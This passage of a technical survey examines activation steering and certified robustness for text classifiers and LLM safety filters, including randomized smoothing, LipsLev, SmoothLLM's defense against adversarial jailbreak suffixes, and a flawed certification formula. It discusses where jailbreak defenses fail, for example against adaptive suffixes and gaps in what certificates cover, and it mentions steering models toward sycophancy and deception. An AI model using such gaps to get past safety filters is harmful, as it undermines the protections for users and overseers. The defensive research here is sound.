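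Correction has limits, and one reason may be that normalization gives all activations roughly the same length. If the steering shift is perpendicular to the original activation and equally long, each accounts for half of the squared length of their sum. If the shift is ten times as long, it accounts for 99%, so little of the original activation remains after rescaling. Pinto cites a proof that as the shift grows, the scores approach the same values for every prompt. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that strongly steered answers lose their connection to the question.

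### Steering along a curve

Activations for a concept may lie on a curved surface, and adding a steering vector can move them off it. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and a vector moves the point at 0° to the point at 90°. The same vector moves the point at −30° to a position 0.52 from the center. Rotating both points by 90° would keep them on the circle.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, propose a method that follows such curves:

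1. Map example activations into a space with fewer dimensions using a polynomial function of degree 2 or 3, so that curved patterns become straighter.
2. In that space, find the direction from the average of the unwanted examples to the average of the wanted ones.
3. During generation, map each new activation into the space, shift it along this direction, and convert the result approximately back.
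4. Add back the part of the original activation that the mapping can't represent.

A straight shift in the new space becomes a curved path in the original activation space, so the change to an activation depends on where it starts. On artificial data shaped like patches of a sphere, the method stayed about three times closer to the surface than linear steering when the curvature was high. This test favors the method because Raval and colleagues built the data to be curved. They also report consistent improvements on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini.

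Their evidence that real activations are curved is less secure. They trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. They then measured the shortest path between two points, mainly by how far the reconstructed activation moves along it, and divided that length by the straight-line distance between the points' coordinates. They interpret a ratio far from 1 as a sign of curvature, but a flat space also gives a ratio of 2 if the reconstruction doubles every distance. The measured path length also increases where the trained networks disagree. Better steering results are more convincing evidence for the method than this ratio.

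### What a straight shift can do

For some behaviors, steering with a fixed vector works about as well as prompting. Bas and Novak tested both methods on the same model, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting scored 87.9. For misaligned behaviors such as sycophancy and deception, steering scored 71.3 and prompting scored 69.4.

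Steering did much worse at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, scoring 51.4 compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can amplify a tendency the model already has but can't supply the specific knowledge such a role requires.

Steered answers were also less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. Across all trials, they averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with around 80 and 88 for prompted answers. The steered averages seem to include strengths that were clearly too high, so a well-chosen strength should lower the scores less.

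## Certificates that text edits cannot change the output

A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit up to a stated size, called the certified radius, changes a classifier's decision. If a spam filter has a certified radius of three words on some email, inserting, deleting or replacing up to three words cannot change how it classifies that email. Linear surrogates, gradient estimates and steering vectors, by contrast, rest on assumptions about how a model behaves near an input, and they can fail without warning.

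Researchers have three main ways to obtain such a proof:

- Bound propagation calculates the range of values that each layer can produce after any allowed edit. It works only if these ranges stay narrow.
- A classifier with a small Lipschitz constant in edit distance has scores that can change only a little per edit. Developers have to build this property in.
- Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text. The vote is stable even if the classifier itself is not.

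### Pushing ranges through a network

The simplest form of bound propagation uses intervals. Suppose the inputs x and y each lie between 0 and 1, and a small network computes

output = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, and the interval for the output runs from 0 to 2. The true output never exceeds 1, because one of the terms is always 0. Interval bounds don't account for such connections between terms, and the excess width tends to grow from layer to layer.

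Linear bounds keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. If d = x − y, the first term is at most 0.5 + 0.5d and the second is at most 0.5 − 0.5d. Adding these bounds cancels d and gives the correct limit of 1.

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes two further problems with text. If an edit can replace any character at any position, the interval at every position must include the embeddings of all characters. The intervals then cover every text of the same length, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label. Insertions and deletions change the length of the text, which a fixed set of intervals can't represent. Earlier methods, including some for transformers, therefore only allowed words to be replaced with synonyms from a short list.

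One workaround runs the first layers on every edited text separately and computes intervals only for the later layers. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended it to insertions and deletions, it certified 61.5% of movie reviews against any single-character edit. Testing every such edit directly showed that the true figure was 67.4%. This exhaustive test was also faster, taking 130 seconds per review compared with 138 for the interval method.

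### Limiting the effect of each character

Abad Rocamora and colleagues propose a much faster method, LipsLev. It calculates a constant G that limits how far the classifier's margin can move per edit:

|margin(S) − margin(S′)| ≤ G × edit distance(S, S′)

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. As with vectors, a large margin protects the decision: the certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down, for whichever other class gives the smallest result. LipsLev obtains G for a simple convolutional classifier as follows:

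1. The classifier turns each character into a vector. Replacing a character moves one vector by at most the largest distance between two embeddings. Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes a vector no longer than the longest embedding. The larger of these two numbers is the constant for this step.
2. A convolution combines the vectors in a window, usually of ten characters, that slides along the text. Every character appears once at each of the ten places in the window, so the constant adds up the largest effects that it can have from all ten.
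3. The classifier sums the results over all positions and multiplies the sum by one weight vector per class. The constant for this step is the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.
4. G is the product of the three constants.

During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1. A margin of 2.3 then certifies at least two edits, and computing the margin takes only one run of the classifier.

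The table shows the share of texts that the classifier labeled correctly, and the share for which it also had a certificate. For each task, the table uses the version of the classifier that certified the most texts at one edit. All edits are single-character edits.

| Task | Correct, no edits | Correct under every 1-character edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
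| Sentiment of short phrases and sentences | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Movie reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The third column comes from trying every edit, so the gap between it and the fourth shows how much robustness the bound fails to prove. On news topics, no one-character edit changed the classifier's output for 62.1% of the texts, but LipsLev could prove this for only 38.8%. LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit. An exhaustive test of two edits was too slow to finish.

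Enforcing the small constant lowers accuracy a lot. On the short-sentence task, the constrained network reached 66%. An ordinary version reached 86% in a separate comparison, but its constant was about 450 and it had no certified texts. Penalizing large constants during training, instead of fixing them at 1, didn't help. With the strongest penalty, one version became stable by nearly ignoring its input. It had certificates for 55.7% of the texts, but its accuracy was 56.2%, barely above the 55.7% it would have gotten by always choosing the more common label.

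These classifiers have a single convolutional layer, and the method doesn't extend to current language models. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and one changed character can alter how a tokenizer splits a whole word.

### A vote over shortened texts

Randomized smoothing avoids these obstacles because it uses only the classifier's outputs. One version draws k of a text's N words at random, keeps them in order, and has the classifier label the shortened text. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label.

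Suppose someone replaces r of the N words. To compare the two texts, draw the same k positions from both. If the draw misses all r edited positions, the two shortened texts are identical, and so are their labels, however erratic the classifier is. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the chance of missing them all is

P = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

In the worst case, every draw that includes an edited word moves a vote from the leading label to the runner-up. The leader then loses a share of 1 − P and the runner-up gains as much. The decision is therefore certain to stay the same if

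vote gap > 2 × (1 − P)

where the vote gap is the leader's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. With 20 words and five kept, one edit gives P = 15/20 = 0.75, so the gap must exceed 0.50. With only two labels, this means a vote of more than 75% to 25%. Two edits require a gap of 0.89. Three would require 1.20, which is impossible because a gap can't exceed 1.

| Words kept, out of 20 | Gap needed for 1 edit | For 2 edits | For 3 edits | Largest possible radius |
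|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.89 | impossible | 2 |
| 10 | impossible | impossible | impossible | 0 |

Keeping fewer words allows larger certificates but also makes the text harder to classify, which narrows the winning margin in the vote. Keeping half or more of the words certifies nothing. Smoothing therefore suits tasks in which a few scattered words reveal the answer.

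The shares must also be estimated from a limited number of votes, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. For example, if 4,000 votes all agree, the leader's true share is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence.

### A formula that certifies too much

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this kind of smoothing to Llama 3 8B. They always keep the system prompt and the chat template, and draw a random share of the user's tokens. They also fine-tune the model to recognize harmful requests from such fragments. Their proof arrives at the condition above, but their theorem and their algorithm use a different one:

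vote gap > 1 − 2P

This threshold is too low by 1. With 20 tokens and five kept, it requires a gap above −0.5 for one edit, which every vote satisfies. Suppose the vote is 60% to 40%. One edited token appears in 25% of the draws, and if all of those switch from the winning label to the other, the vote becomes 35% to 65%, which flips a decision the formula had certified.

The error invalidates the certified sizes that Cheng and colleagues report:

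| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius under the correct condition | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 28 | about 6 | 34.2% |

They recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, which hardly reduces accuracy on MMLU but in fact certifies no edits. The only setting in the table that can certify more than one edit halves the accuracy. Their tests against existing attacks don't depend on the formula, so the error doesn't affect those results.

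### Deleting words to cover insertions

Drawing fixed positions works for replacements, but one inserted word shifts all later positions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, solve this by deleting each word independently with probability p and closing the gaps. If someone inserts a word, the random deletion removes it with probability p, and what remains follows the same distribution as a shortened copy of the original. A similar argument covers deleted and replaced words. The condition for r edits of any kind has the same form as before:

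vote gap ≥ 2 × (1 − pʳ)

Here pʳ is the chance that the deletion removes r given words. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small transformer, on shortened texts. They used 1,000 copies of each text to choose a label and another 4,000 to calculate its radius. The last column of the table gives the formula's result when the vote is unanimous.

| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius in words | Largest possible radius |
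|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Movie reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

On spam and LUN, the typical text reached the largest radius that the deletion rate allows. The classifier can evidently recognize these texts almost every time from about 25 random words. Movie reviews are about as long as the spam emails, but their typical radius was only 2, which corresponds to a vote of roughly 70% to 77% for the winning label. Smoothing also reduced accuracy most on reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on single words such as "not", which random deletion often removes.

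Smoothing does far better than LipsLev on news topics. It loses 1.5 points of accuracy and typically certifies texts against edits to two words, whereas LipsLev is right about 75% of the time and certifies only 14% of texts against edits to two characters. The units don't match exactly, since typing a space in the middle of a word counts as one character edit but two word edits. LipsLev's certificates are certain, however, while those from smoothing hold with 95% confidence and need thousands of runs per text.

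For the typical SatNews article, a radius of eight words covers at least 10⁵⁴ texts, far more than anyone could test one by one. The classifier can also be robust beyond the radius, because the proof allows for the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. In five automated tests of word and character changes, the smoothed SatNews classifier kept an accuracy of at least 82%, while the ordinary one fell as low as 51%. This comparison is biased toward the smoothed classifier, because it is slower to test and tests that ran out of time counted as survived.

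### Longer texts, higher deletion rates

A fixed deletion rate treats all texts alike, although long ones can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognizable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the length:

deletion rate = the larger of p and 1 − k / length

Once a text is long enough, this keeps about k words on average. If k is 20 and p is 90%, the rate is 90% for a text of 200 words and 98% for one of 1,000. For replaced words, the largest possible radius rises from 6 to 34.

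Insertions and deletions complicate the proof because they change the text's length and therefore the deletion rate. Matching shortened copies of the original and edited text then have different probabilities. Huang and colleagues derive limits on the vote that allow for this difference. To certify a radius of r, their algorithm checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r.

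On four tasks, the adaptive methods raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier smoothing methods, and accuracy fell by at most 2%. Most of the gain came from long texts. A refined version, which searches for the best number of words to keep in each length group, produced the largest certificates.

### Certified safety filters

A safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless is a classifier, so smoothing can certify it. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) smoothed a filter based on GPT-4o by randomly replacing tokens in each copy of the prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, the average certified radius was 2.02 replaced tokens. For a filter based on Llama 3 8B, it was 6.41 when only tokens in a padded region at the end of the prompt could change. The two figures don't show which filter is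 more robust because they allow changes to different parts of the prompt.

To calculate the radius, Chen and colleagues look for the worst possible filter that would still flag the observed share of copies of the original prompt. One can find it by sorting the possible copies by how much rarer they become when someone edits the prompt, then adding them to the flagged set, starting with the most affected, until they make up the observed share. This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag with the most favorable items first and can split an item to fill the remaining space. Since a real filter either flags a copy or doesn't, a version that can't split items gives a tighter result.

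The radius also depends on how many copies must trigger the filter. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold far below one half. In the 20-word example with five words kept, suppose the filter flags every copy of a harmful prompt. After r edits, it still flags at least a share P of them. A majority rule certifies two edits, because P falls below 50% at the third. If 10% of the copies are enough to block a prompt, the radius grows to six. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms, since a harmless prompt is blocked if the filter flags a tenth of its copies.

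Some prompts include an image, and text and an image that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Delattre and colleagues show that separate certificates for the text and the image don't combine into a certificate for both. Suppose the filter flags all copies of a prompt, and a text edit and an image edit can each affect 40% of the copies. Either edit alone leaves at least 60% flagged, but both together may leave only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, less than a majority. They therefore derive a joint certificate that specifies how far the image can change for a given number of edited tokens.

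Certificates are especially useful for randomized defenses because a failed attack is weak evidence that they work. Chen and colleagues point out that randomness can keep a search from finding a harmful edit that still exists. In their tests, several randomized defenses appeared more than 60% robust to a 20-token suffix, although a suffix that long should be able to change the meaning of most requests.

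### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies voting to a chat model's replies. The system makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and has the model reply to all of them. A judge labels each reply as harmful or harmless, and the system returns a reply with the majority label. The defense relies on the fragility of adversarial suffixes. Changing a small share of their characters often made them less than a tenth as likely to work.

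Its guarantee requires an assumption about the attack, unlike the certificates for classifiers. Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix works as long as fewer than k of its characters have changed and always fails once k or more have. Let α be the chance that a randomly altered copy changes at least k characters of the suffix. With N copies, the chance that the system returns a harmless reply is then

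sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N − t)

This is the chance that at least half of the copies disable the suffix. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and each copy changes 24 characters. If k is 6, α is about 98%, and two copies are enough to block the suffix more than 99.9% of the time.

Altering characters also makes ordinary prompts harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and that of Vicuna, another early model, from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids most of this loss by replying to the original prompt whenever the vote comes out harmless. But as described, this variant can't protect the model, so the description probably contains a mistake. If a suffix fails on the altered copies, the vote comes out harmless, and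 the system then replies to the original prompt with the suffix intact.

### When success fades gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The success rate declined gradually as they changed more characters, with no sudden drop to zero. For Llama 2 and characters changed at random positions, they fitted the curve

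success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

where k is the number of changed characters in the suffix. The curve gives about 15% at two characters, 4% at six and 2% at ten, and it never falls below 1.3%. When the changed characters were next to each other, the rate fell more slowly and leveled off at about 4%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the original assumption overly conservative, but their data show the opposite. Assuming that a suffix never works after k changes makes the defense look safer than it is.

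They replace it with a weaker assumption, that a suffix still works with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. The chance that a single copy disables the suffix is then at least

(1 − ε) × chance that at least k suffix characters change

The rest of the calculation stays the same. In their example, an organization accepts an ε of 5%, which the fitted curve reaches at k = 6. For the 240-character prompt, each copy then disables the suffix with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%. They suggest ten copies to reach a 95% guarantee, but by their formula two copies give 99.5%.

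That figure is too optimistic in general, because the proof and the data use ε differently. The proof needs a limit that holds for each suffix, whereas the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every alteration and the others survive none. The average survival rate is still 5%, but the vote fails on the suffixes that always survive, no matter how many copies it uses. Voting reduces chance variation between copies of one prompt but doesn't remove differences between prompts. It would be safer to measure how often each suffix survives and report the worst ones separately.

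The curves also describe two old models and the attacks available when the researchers collected the data. Attacks that reword a request in ordinary language were harder to disrupt and would need a larger k. The certificate assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense, so it can't cover suffixes designed to survive random changes. Robey and colleagues tested one adapted attack and found it no stronger than the original, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that other adapted attacks would be no stronger.

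### Certified size and meaning

All of these certificates count edits, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A certificate with a radius of two words does not cover a faithful paraphrase that replaces most of the words, but it does cover the deletion of "not", which should change the answer.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity in meaning, and a larger certified radius wouldn't fix this. Suppose a classifier correctly gives different labels to two texts that are d edits apart. Their certified radii must add up to less than d, because otherwise some text would lie within both and need both labels. For example, changing the last word of the review "The film was good" to "bad" reverses the correct label. A classifier that labels both versions correctly must have a radius of zero on each, since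 a positive radius on either would mean that both get the same label.

The largest useful certificate therefore depends on the task. Signs of spam and unreliable news are spread throughout a text, so small edits rarely change the correct label, and a radius of six or eight words is plausible. In tasks that involve sentiment, negation or precise instructions, the correct answer often depends on one word. Language models already overlook many such one-word changes, and training them for larger certificates could make them overlook more.

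Long suffixes raise the same problem for safety filters. Chen and colleagues note that adding an instruction to refuse and explain the danger can make a harmful request harmless. A filter certified against every suffix of that length would still have to block the harmless version.

Certificates based on lists of synonyms cover edits that better preserve meaning, but not new sentence structures or typos. Edit-based certificates can't cover heavy typos either. The typo test in *Brittlebench* misspells about 20 words in a 40-word question, while the typical radius for news texts of similar length is two.

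### Open-ended answers

A vote needs a fixed set of labels. If a model writes 1,000 answers to altered copies of a question, they may all be different, leaving no majority answer to certify. One can group the answers by meaning or have a judge label them, but the certificate then covers only the group or the label. The judge's mistakes also carry over to the certificate. Robey and colleagues found that some judges classify a reply as harmful when the model only responds that the altered prompt makes no sense.

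A certified filter has a similarly narrow guarantee. If it flags a harmful prompt with a certified radius of two tokens, it will also flag every version with up to two tokens replaced. But if it misses a harmful prompt, the certificate can guarantee that nearby versions get through too. The certificate also doesn't limit how the chat model's reply changes when a prompt passes the filter. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers the reply, but only its label as harmful or harmless, so two versions of a question could get harmless answers that contradict each other.
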